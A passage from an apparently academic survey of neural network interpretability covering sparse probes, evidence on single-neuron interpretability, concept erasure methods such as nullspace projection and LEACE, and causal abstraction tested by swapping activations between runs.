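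In practice, researchers more often use *sparse probing*, in which they train and test a probe on only a few units. *ESSI* adds units from a ranked list until a linear probe on them reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on every unit, up to a limit of 64. The number of units needed is a rough measure of how widely the network spreads the concept, but it also depends on the mix of inputs. With the ten horse units and the original thousand photographs, five units are enough for 95% accuracy even though they miss half of the horses, because always answering "no horse" already gets 90%. If half of the photographs showed horses, the probe would need nine units.

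Choosing the units with the highest individual scores can produce a set of near-duplicates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* avoids this by building the set one unit at a time. After each choice, it removes what that unit accounts for, then adds the unit that best complements those already chosen. This suits a concept such as "dog" when different units respond to different breeds, but it can miss pure synergy, where two units are useful only together. A linear probe would miss such a pair even if it had both units.

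*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* applies similar reasoning to controlling a model. Its score for each unit, the information that firing gives about which of two datasets a text came from, can be written as:

I = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here p and q are the unit's firing rates on the two datasets, and H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. Rates of 90% and 5% give the 0.620 bits that the horse feature carries when half of the photographs show horses. The method adds these amounts over all units to measure how far apart the datasets are. This sum counts redundant information repeatedly, so it can be well above the 1 bit needed to identify the dataset. When choosing units to steer with, however, the method accounts for those already chosen.

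One test prompted Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question about a topic and used steering to try to select one of seven kinds of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. At the best steering strength, the scores for matching the intended kind were above 0.9 for four kinds and between about 0.6 and 0.7 for the other three. Groups of units chosen by their information can therefore help control a model, even if no single unit can be clearly labeled.

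Sparse probes are less suitable for finding the best label for each unit. In the hospital data, they missed the most selective pairs that Knauer and colleagues found by checking every combination. This is probably because a probe is trained only to predict the concept, and a unit that also responds to other things may predict it just as well.

### Evidence on single neurons

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, review evidence that recombining units makes them easier for people to understand. In one experiment, people tried to spot the odd word out in groups based on the dimensions of word vectors. They were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with sparse vectors derived from them. *NeuronScope* (2026)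 adds that trying to give a polysemantic neuron a single description produces vague generalisations.

In 2023, raters gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata now argues that the field misread this evidence. Using newer tools on Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

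Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing of concepts to growth during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The image classifier InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. This is evidence against the theory that networks mix concepts because they run out of neurons.

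Some of the apparent mixing also came from looking only at neurons' inputs. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the model's predictions both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". A list of concepts based on the preceding text would have no good match for this neuron, but "the next word is John" fits. Because "John" names different things in these texts, the neuron represents one concept only if that concept is the word itself. Cammarata likewise accepts that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

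The two sides have also tested different things. Knauer and colleagues fixed their list of diagnoses in advance and required a statistically significant match, and under 1% of neurons passed. Cammarata's estimate allows a description written after seeing what the neuron does. Neither figure refutes the other, since they come from very different networks and a neuron can have a clear function that isn't on the list. However, descriptions written afterwards need a demanding test. Tigges and colleagues found that their descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire with 95% accuracy against random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. They also describe a neuron for Colorado that has a second role involving tornadoes, which is rare enough that a test can miss it. Responding to their work, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) emphasises how much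 depends on the choice of data.

Even if most neurons have a single function, a network may need many of them at once. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose with model size from about 14,000 to 286,000. Sparse autoencoders may offer no advantage here, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the autoencoders' own.

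Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether selected neurons could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Many neurons have a describable function, and the view that most are arbitrary mixtures now looks wrong, at least for recent language models. However, a neuron with a describable function is not necessarily the network's whole representation of a concept.

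### Networks without concept-like parts

All of these methods assume that a network contains units that correspond to concepts, but a network may not need such units. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which is essential although it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network could have similar internal quantities that match no concept on any list of input properties, and a researcher could easily mistake them for noise or mixtures of concepts.

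Sparse autoencoders can also produce clean matches that misdescribe the network. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions. A large enough autoencoder could instead learn nine units, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each unit would match its concept perfectly, even though the network has no separate part for red circles. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could learn a separate unit for every input in its training data. Image networks seem to combine some concepts by addition. Klindt and colleagues found that the activations for an elephant and for a pink ball roughly add up to those for a picture of both.

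The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more general version of the argument, holding that a system can follow a rule without containing an explicit statement of it. A chess program might move its knights correctly through the interaction of many small processes, with no part that represents the rule for knights. If every process needed an explicit representation to work from, another process would have to interpret that representation, and it would need a representation of its own, and so on without end. Some processes must therefore work without one.

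In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts but doubts that single units represent them. Freiesleben counts a unit as representing a concept only if the unit is active when the concept is present and changing the unit changes the concept's role in the prediction. In the evidence reviewed, units often met the first condition only weakly and failed the second. Networks may also rely on patterns that people have no concept for, such as textures that happen to predict the right label.

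Even where a network has concepts, their boundaries may be unfamiliar. Räz compares this to colour words. A language with fewer colour words than another divides the whole range of colours differently, rather than just lacking some of the other's categories. A network with limited capacity might likewise have a unit whose range overlaps with "horse", "donkey" and "cow" without coinciding with any of them. The unit would get a middling score for each, much as a noisy horse detector would for "horse".

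## Removing a concept to test whether its information is used

A network trained only to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes may carry information about horses, because horses are mostly outdoors. A probe could then detect from the network's activations whether a photograph contains a horse, even though the network never uses those activations to identify horses. A probe measures an association, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that a layer and a behaviour may be associated only because some other concept, encoded earlier, affects both.

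*Concept erasure* tests whether a network uses the information its activations carry about a concept. A researcher removes whatever predicts the concept from a layer's activations, tries to leave the rest unchanged, and runs the remaining layers on the result. If performance falls, the network was presumably using the information. Removing only that information is hard because the same activations also carry information about many other things.

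### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (2020), by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, introduced the method that many later experiments used. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept gives each activation a weight, and its score is the weighted sum. If h is the list of activations and w the list of weights, subtracting the right multiple of w brings the score to zero:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) × w

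If a layer has just two activations, (2, 1), and a probe has weights (3, 4), the score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Since w·w is 25, we subtract 0.4 times the weights, or (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a score of 0. The formula gives every input a score of 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish horses from anything else. The points with a score of 0 form the probe's *nullspace*, and the formula moves each pair of activations to the nearest point in it.

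A new probe can often still predict the concept, because several directions may each capture part of it. So the method trains another probe on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes one direction for a yes-or-no concept, and up to one per label for a concept with more than two labels.

### Amnesic probing

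In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed one property from each word's final activations and passed the result to the step that predicts the word. In their main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before the removal was 94%.

They added two controls. Any damage to the activations might lower accuracy, so one control removes the same number of directions at random. The other gives the true labels back as extra inputs and retrains the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the loss. These are the results for five of the six properties, in per cent:

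| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

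Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can decode but the model apparently doesn't use. A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not harm prediction. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for prediction was only 0.085, though six is a small sample.

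Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them at the end. The result is also less clear when the word is hidden, as it was for the predictions BERT was trained on. Removing phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. So the experiment shows that one step of BERT can do without this information when the word is visible, but it does not show that BERT ignores the information.

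### LEACE

Elazar and colleagues used nullspace projection to remove information about the 45 parts of speech, which took out 585 directions from a layer with only 768 activations. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, replaces the repeated probes of nullspace projection with a single formula.

The formula relies on the fact that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every label. The "if" direction is easy to prove. For the group of activations that share a label, a linear probe's average score equals its score at the group's average activation. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, replacing each activation's score with the group's average score does not increase the average loss. If all the groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, so guessing that score every time does at least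 as well as the probe. The linear V-information about the concept, which measures the information a linear probe can use, is therefore zero.

For a yes-or-no concept such as "horse", LEACE works as follows:

1. Find the average activation for horses and for everything else, and take the difference d.
2. *Whiten* the activations, which means transforming them so that all directions have the same variance and none are correlated.
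3. Project out the direction that d has become.
4. Undo the whitening.

If μ is the overall average and Σ is the table of variances and covariances (assumed invertible here), the four steps reduce to:

h′ = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

The bracket measures how far an activation lies towards the horse average, allowing for correlations among the neurons. LEACE moves the activation back by that amount along d. Of the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. The guarantee applies to the data used to calculate the averages, but He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it doesn't automatically extend to new data.

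It also doesn't extend to nonlinear readers. The neuron described earlier outputs 0 for horses and −1 or 1, equally often, for everything else. Its average output is 0 both for horses and for everything else, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, and a next layer that squares the output can still identify every horse. A network that performs as well after LEACE as before may therefore be using the concept in a form that LEACE doesn't remove.

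Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. These are the word accuracies after removal, starting from 94.1%:

| Property | Nullspace projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
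| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With nullspace projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses either property. This is probably because the method needed so many directions: 779 for grammatical relations and 765 for the 45 parts of speech. Removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing of the 768 activations. LEACE needed at most 45 directions, and its targeted removal did more damage than random removal every time. The same was true of a simpler method that removes the differences between label averages without whitening.

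The better test therefore still shows that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller. Accuracy falls by 23 points for the 45 labels, instead of about 80. Most of the original drop probably came from removing other information along with the parts of speech.

### Harding's two conditions

Harding describes what an ideal erasure would have to achieve, as a way of testing the Use criterion. Let a(h) be the edited version of an activation pattern h, and let g be a probe that gives a probability to each label. The edit has to meet two conditions:

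- Ablate: every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for how the rest of the network reads the concept becomes less certain, so that H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).
- Control: for every other property, the plausible probes' predictions stay approximately the same, with a KL divergence close to zero.

If removing a concept makes the network's output worse in the way expected from losing that concept, the network was using the information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If it loses the information about grammatical number, the probabilities should move to about 50% each. A move to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also be worse performance, but it would suggest that the edit had disturbed tense instead of number.

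Nobody can fully check either condition, so evidence that a network uses a concept's information comes in degrees. The ablate condition covers every plausible probe, but which probes are plausible is an open question. Nullspace projection removes only what linear probes can detect, and a nonlinear probe can often still recover the concept. The control condition covers every other property, including any that people have no word for. Harding recommends training several probes for each property, controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and comparing the edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size.

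The two conditions also tend to conflict. An edit strong enough to make every probe for number fail will tend to disturb other information in the same activations. Nullspace projection makes this worse because it leaves its probes as uncertain as possible, while the ablate condition requires only that they be less certain than before. A gentler edit could satisfy both conditions, but it might change the output too little to interpret. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can separate them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

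### "Goes" and "walk"

Correlation causes trouble even for someone who already knows the right direction to erase. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, demonstrate this with a made-up language model whose activations have two separate parts. One part encodes whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the other encodes its stem, "go" or "walk". The model produces only two words: "goes", 70% of the time, and "walk", 30% of the time. The entropy of number is:

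H(Z) = 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) = 0.360 + 0.521 = 0.88 bits

Erasing the number part, which is the correct part to erase, leaves the stem untouched. Because "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural in this model, the stem still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number. Reducing that information to zero would require erasing the stem as well, and the model could then no longer select which verb to use.

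Guerner and colleagues solve this by changing the distribution on which they measure information. They take the number part from one context and the stem part from another, chosen independently, so that every combination occurs:

| | Singular (70%) | Plural (30%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stem "go" (70%) | goes, 49% | go, 21% |
| Stem "walk" (30%) | walks, 21% | walk, 9% |

After recombination, the verb is singular 70% of the time whatever its stem, so the stem carries zero bits about number and the number part carries all 0.88 bits. Mutual information calculated on recombined activations is called *counterfactual mutual information*, written I_q. Using I_q no longer penalises a researcher for leaving the stem unchanged.

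This measure also needs no probe, because the model's own output step turns the recombined activations into probabilities for the next word, and the word's form supplies the label. Using the output step as the decoder resolves which decoder to allow, at least for concepts that are reflected in the choice of the next word.

Let H be the whole activation, H_C the part that is supposed to hold the concept, H_R the rest, and X the next word. Guerner and colleagues define four criteria, each of which is perfectly met when the quantity is zero:

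- Erasure: the rest carries no information about the concept. I_q(Z;H_R)
- Encapsulation: the concept part carries all of it. I_q(Z;H) − I_q(Z;H_C)
- Stability: the rest keeps everything else that helps to predict the next word. I_q(X;H|Z) − I_q(X;H_R|Z)
- Containment: the concept part carries nothing else about the next word. I_q(X;H_C|Z)

Erasure and stability roughly correspond to Harding's ablate and control conditions. Encapsulation and containment apply the same standards to the part that the researcher removed. In the toy model, the split between number and stem meets all four conditions.

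Searching for the split that best meets the criteria would take too much computation, so Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a single direction and then scored it. They tested verbal number in English ("walks" against "walk") and the gender of adjectives in French ("français" against "française"). The scores below are fractions of the original information, expressed so that 1 is ideal. They are estimates, so they can exceed 1.

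| | Erasure | Encapsulation | Stability | Containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English number, GPT-2 Large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| English number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| French gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

For English, one direction out of more than a thousand contained more than half of the information about grammatical number, and removing it did almost no harm to anything else. Between a fifth and a quarter of the information remained in the other directions. This could be because LEACE finds its direction from correlated data, or because the models encode part of the concept nonlinearly. We can't determine which from this experiment.

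They also tried to control what the models wrote by replacing the concept part of an activation with the concept part from contexts that called for the other form, then checking whether the models preferred that form. In English, the edited models did so nearly as often as the unedited models had chosen the correct verb. This is strong evidence that the output step uses the information in the direction, even though the direction fell well short of the ideal on encapsulation.

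The method failed in French. Erasing the gender direction did not significantly reduce the model's accuracy, and trying to set the gender produced the intended form less often than the model chose the correct form after erasure alone. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model, which is smaller than the English ones and had less training data, and note that smaller English models also did noticeably worse on grammatical number. That is plausible, but the same failure would occur if the model didn't encode gender in a single direction.

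### Removing the wrong direction

In the toy model, we already know which part represents number. In a real network, researchers have to find that part from examples in which concepts are correlated, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that probes are unreliable for this. They prove that a linear probe may give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. This is because training tends to favour the decision boundary furthest from the nearest examples, and giving weight to the correlated feature can increase that distance.

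Kumar and colleagues illustrate the damage with profession and gender. To put numbers on their example, suppose that a layer has two activations, the first for profession (positive for doctors) and the second for gender. A profession classifier uses only the sign of the first, so it ignores gender. Two doctors of different genders have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). A good gender probe would have weights (0, 1), but correlation in the data has shifted this probe's weights to (0.6, 0.8).

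Projecting out the tilted direction turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). The classifier no longer labels the first doctor as a doctor, but it still labels the second as one. This dependence on gender comes only from the edit, but someone using amnesic probing would conclude from the drop in accuracy that the classifier had already been using gender.

The same thing happened in experiments. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, which gave them no reason to use it, and then applied nullspace projection. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" or "never". The classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60% when the erased concept was the author's gender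 or race. Stopping the projection early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, changing the concept in the text already shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points by the time accuracy began to drop.

Removing random directions is a weak control when the probe's direction is tilted toward other features the task needs. Removing the probe's direction then damages those features, while removing random directions mostly leaves them intact.

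LEACE doesn't train a probe, but the averages it equalises are affected by correlation too. He and colleagues prove that this leaves no good option. Take the thousand photographs in which 80 of the 100 horses stand on grass, as do 100 of the other 900 subjects. We want to erase "horse" and keep "grass". Ideally, a linear probe could not detect horses among the photographs with grass, or among those without. Each of these two groups would then have one average, m₁ with grass and m₀ without, whether or not there is a horse. The overall averages would be:

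horses: 0.80 × m₁ + 0.20 × m₀

everything else: 0.11 × m₁ + 0.89 × m₀

LEACE makes these two equal, which is possible only if m₁ = m₀, and then a linear probe can't detect grass either. So the eraser must either destroy the linear information about grass or leave horses detectable among photographs with grass or among those without it. This holds for any nonzero correlation between horses and grass.

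In a study of erasure as a way to protect privacy, He and colleagues found the second outcome in practice. They applied LEACE to activations from four image models for 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four models, the erased attribute was still detectable among faces that shared the other attribute. With chest X-rays, they erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. When tested on all patients together, a probe for the tube did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, so the erasure looked successful. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

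Their alternative equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. This comes closer to meeting the control condition for a test of use, though it leaves in place whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube. Harding also mentions the option of running the test only on inputs where the two properties are uncorrelated.

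### Scoring the interventions

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) developed scores for the concerns about erasure in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door" and edited the information about the subject's number. They then used probes trained on separate data to measure completeness and selectivity. *Completeness* is how closely the probe's prediction for the subject matches the goal, which is 50–50 after a removal and the opposite number after an alteration. *Selectivity* here is how little the prediction for the other noun ("keys") changes. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing scores poorly despite its perfect selectivity.

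No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear edits did better in the early and middle layers, while linear edits did better in the later ones. The two methods that removed grammatical number, nullspace projection and another linear method, were far less reliable than methods that switched it between singular and plural. This comparison didn't include LEACE. More reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, which suggests that the reliability scores measure something that affects the network's output.

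*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used the same three scores to compare a new method for altering concepts with three older ones, in Llama 3 8B and in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. The new method had perfect completeness and was the most reliable on every set of sentences except one testing reflexive pronouns, where an older method disturbed other information less. Perfect completeness means that a separate probe decodes the intended value after the edit. It doesn't guarantee that the network registers the same value, since the edit might exploit a direction that only probes respond to.

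A stricter check compares the edit with a real change to the input. Guerner and colleagues used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food, and leave the rest alone. The resulting change in a classifier's rating is the true effect of that aspect, and an edit to the activations should reproduce it. They scored how well the direction of the predicted change matched the true one, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no relation. For a classifier based on GPT-2, nullspace projection and LEACE both scored 1.00, while the best other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.59. Substituting the concept part of the activations instead of erasing it barely helped. With BERT, substitution improved LEACE's score from 0.77 to 0.58 on five-point ratings, slightly better than the best alternative at 0.63.

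Even a precise edit can mislead researchers because, as Harding points out, the network may have backup mechanisms that cancel its effect. In a language model, for example, erasing grammatical number from one word's activations leaves it in the activations of the surrounding words, and a later layer can copy it back. Performance then stays about the same even though the network normally uses the erased information. Harding suggests converting the activations after each later layer into a prediction, as the logit lens does, to see any effect before other parts of the network compensate for it.

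Unnatural activations cause the opposite error. In BERT's training data, every subject of a present-tense verb was singular or plural, so activations with no number information may lie far from any that the later layers were trained to process. The output of those layers could get worse for that reason alone, and the disturbance can grow from layer to layer. Guerner and colleagues' recombined activations have a similar problem because they deliberately include pairings that the model would never produce. Altering number should be less risky than removing it, because real activations exist for both values, and a researcher can even copy the replacement from a run of the network on another sentence.

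## Swapping activations to find a feature's causal role

Erasing information can show that a network needs it, but not how the network uses it. A more specific test copies activations from one run of the network into another and compares the result with the prediction of a *causal model*, a small set of variables with rules for how some determine others. If every swap has the same effect in the network as in the causal model, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, even though it leaves out most of the network's detail.

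### The hierarchical equality task

Psychologists use the *hierarchical equality task* to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. AABB and ABCD get "yes", while ABCC gets "no". The obvious causal model has two intermediate variables: L records whether the objects in the first pair are the same or different, and R records this for the second pair. The answer is "yes" when L and R have the same value.

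Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons holds L. The researcher picks a *base* input, AABC, and a *source* input, DEFF. The network correctly answers "no" to both. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values.
3. Let the later layers finish, and read the answer.

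This is an *interchange intervention*. In the causal model, the same swap changes L from "same" to "different". R is already "different", so the model predicts "yes". The network gave "no" for both inputs, so a "yes" can't come from copying the source's answer.

A single swap doesn't rule out other hypotheses. If the neurons held the identity of the first object instead, the swap would turn AABC into DABC, and the answer would also be "yes". A second swap, with DDEF as the source, separates the two hypotheses. If the neurons hold L, the swap replaces "same" with "same" and the answer stays "no". If they hold the first object, the base again becomes DABC and the answer changes to "yes".

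*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both. In symbols, for every input x and intervention i:

τ(network on x after i) = causal model on τ(x) after τ(i)

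Here τ maps the network's states and interventions to those of the causal model. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing gives an IIA of 50%.

### Language inference in 2021

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) sets out this method and contrasts it with probing. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that it adds the first two and then the third. If (1, 2, 3) is the base input and (4, 5, 6) is the source, replacing the base's activations for the partial sum with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A probe might also detect the third number at that location. But if the swap always gives the predicted answer, the source's third number has no effect on the output, so the network isn't using the information about it at that location.

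Their main experiment used networks that judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A program generated the sentences, which combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways, and labelled each pair by comparing the words, then the phrases, then the whole sentences. The researchers used simplified versions of this procedure as the causal models. For each model, they looked for a place in the network that behaved like one of the model's variables, such as the relation between the two sentences' object phrases.

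They compared a network based on BERT with one based on an LSTM, an older design. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right, but on new examples BERT scored 88% and the LSTM 46%. BERT partly matched the causal structure and the LSTM did not, which suggests why BERT generalised better. A probe's accuracy could not have suggested this.

### Learning where to swap

The 2021 study looked for variables in whole groups of neurons. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes, swapping neurons implicitly assumes that a variable is located in particular ones. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong, using a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two neurons:

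h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. With p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, swapping p in the causal model makes both inputs true, so the output should be "true". But swapping h₁ in the network gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

The swap fails because each neuron mixes p and q. The weights apply a 20-degree rotation, so rotating the activations back recovers p and q as separate coordinates. If we swap the first coordinate and then reapply the original rotation, the neurons have values 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

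*Distributed alignment search* learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable in the causal model gets. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the method rotates both lists of activations, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's outputs closer to the causal model's predictions.

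Geiger and colleagues tested this on a network with three layers of 16 neurons that had learned the hierarchical equality task perfectly. Each variable got eight coordinates. These are the IIA scores for three causal models, in per cent, with the best result from searching groups of neurons for comparison:

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Neuron search, layer 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
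| L and R | 100 | 57 | 50 | 60 |
| L only | 90 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| First object | 52 | 53 | 51 | 50 |

The first layer thus seems to compute both relations, which a search restricted to neurons would have missed. However, the scores were computed on the same swaps that the method used to learn the rotation, so the scores alone don't rule out overfitting.

Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the coordinates for L held the relation itself or only the objects, from which later layers could compute it. They learned a second rotation within those coordinates to find the first object, and its IIA was only about 50%. The result was different in a BERT model that classified inferences such as "in a taxi, therefore in a car". A variable for whether one word entails the other had an IIA of 100% in layer 9, but a second rotation split its coordinates into one part for each word, with an IIA of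 97–98%. So the activations that appeared to represent "taxi entails car" held the two words instead, despite the perfect IIA in the first test.

Researchers have since extended distributed alignment search to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced the hand-picked number of coordinates with a learned one, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the method to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year.

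### Inheriting content from a variable

A successful swap shows that part of a network plays a certain role. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that this part also inherits the content of the variable it realises. In their version of the equality task, the first pair consists of shapes and the second of faces, so R means something like "these two faces have the same expression". They check R against Harding's three criteria:

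- Information: in normal operation, R always matches whether the expressions are the same. If they are the same half of the time, R carries 1 bit about this, which is all there is.
- Use: the answer depends on R, and R has to be right for the system to work properly.
- Misrepresentation: if both faces are smiling and a researcher sets R to "different", R is wrong, and so is the answer if L is right.

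They also construct a network by hand to show what might realise such a variable. Two neurons compare inputs x₁ and x₂, one computing max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁). If the inputs are equal, both neurons output zero. Otherwise exactly one has a positive output. Both neurons must therefore be zero to establish that the inputs are equal, so the vehicle for "same" is the pair. In a trained network, the vehicle is more likely to be a set of rotated coordinates.

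Misrepresentation is harder to establish in a trained network than in the causal model. Suppose a network fits the causal model except that one particular pair of different faces puts it in the state for "same", and it then gives the wrong answer. We could call this a misrepresentation, but a causal model whose variable means "same, or this particular pair" would fit the network perfectly, and under that model the state is correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that we can call the state an error only if we have a reason to prefer the first model, though it is less accurate. The reason might be that the first model is simpler and predicts better in general, or that the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

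### Allowing any alignment

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if it can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
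- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues' result on recovering prompts from activations supports the assumption that different inputs stay distinct in language models.

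In the proof, the alignment function is in effect an enormous lookup table that carries out the algorithm itself. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so the function can recode the activations so that each coordinate identifies the whole input. Any of the algorithm's variables can then be read from any coordinate. A swap produces a combination of coordinates that never occurs in normal operation, so the function can map that combination back to whatever activations give the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

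Sutter and colleagues tested whether such functions can be learned in practice. On held-out swaps in the hierarchical equality task, linear alignments again did much worse in the third layer than in the first. With a flexible nonlinear alignment, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, which removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network computes L and R. The nonlinear alignment also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random, untrained weights.

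They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like "Ana and Ben found a map, and Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ana". The causal model's only variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Nonlinear alignments reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because untrained models can't do the task and so don't meet its last assumption. The result suggests that the alignment itself had learned to do the task.

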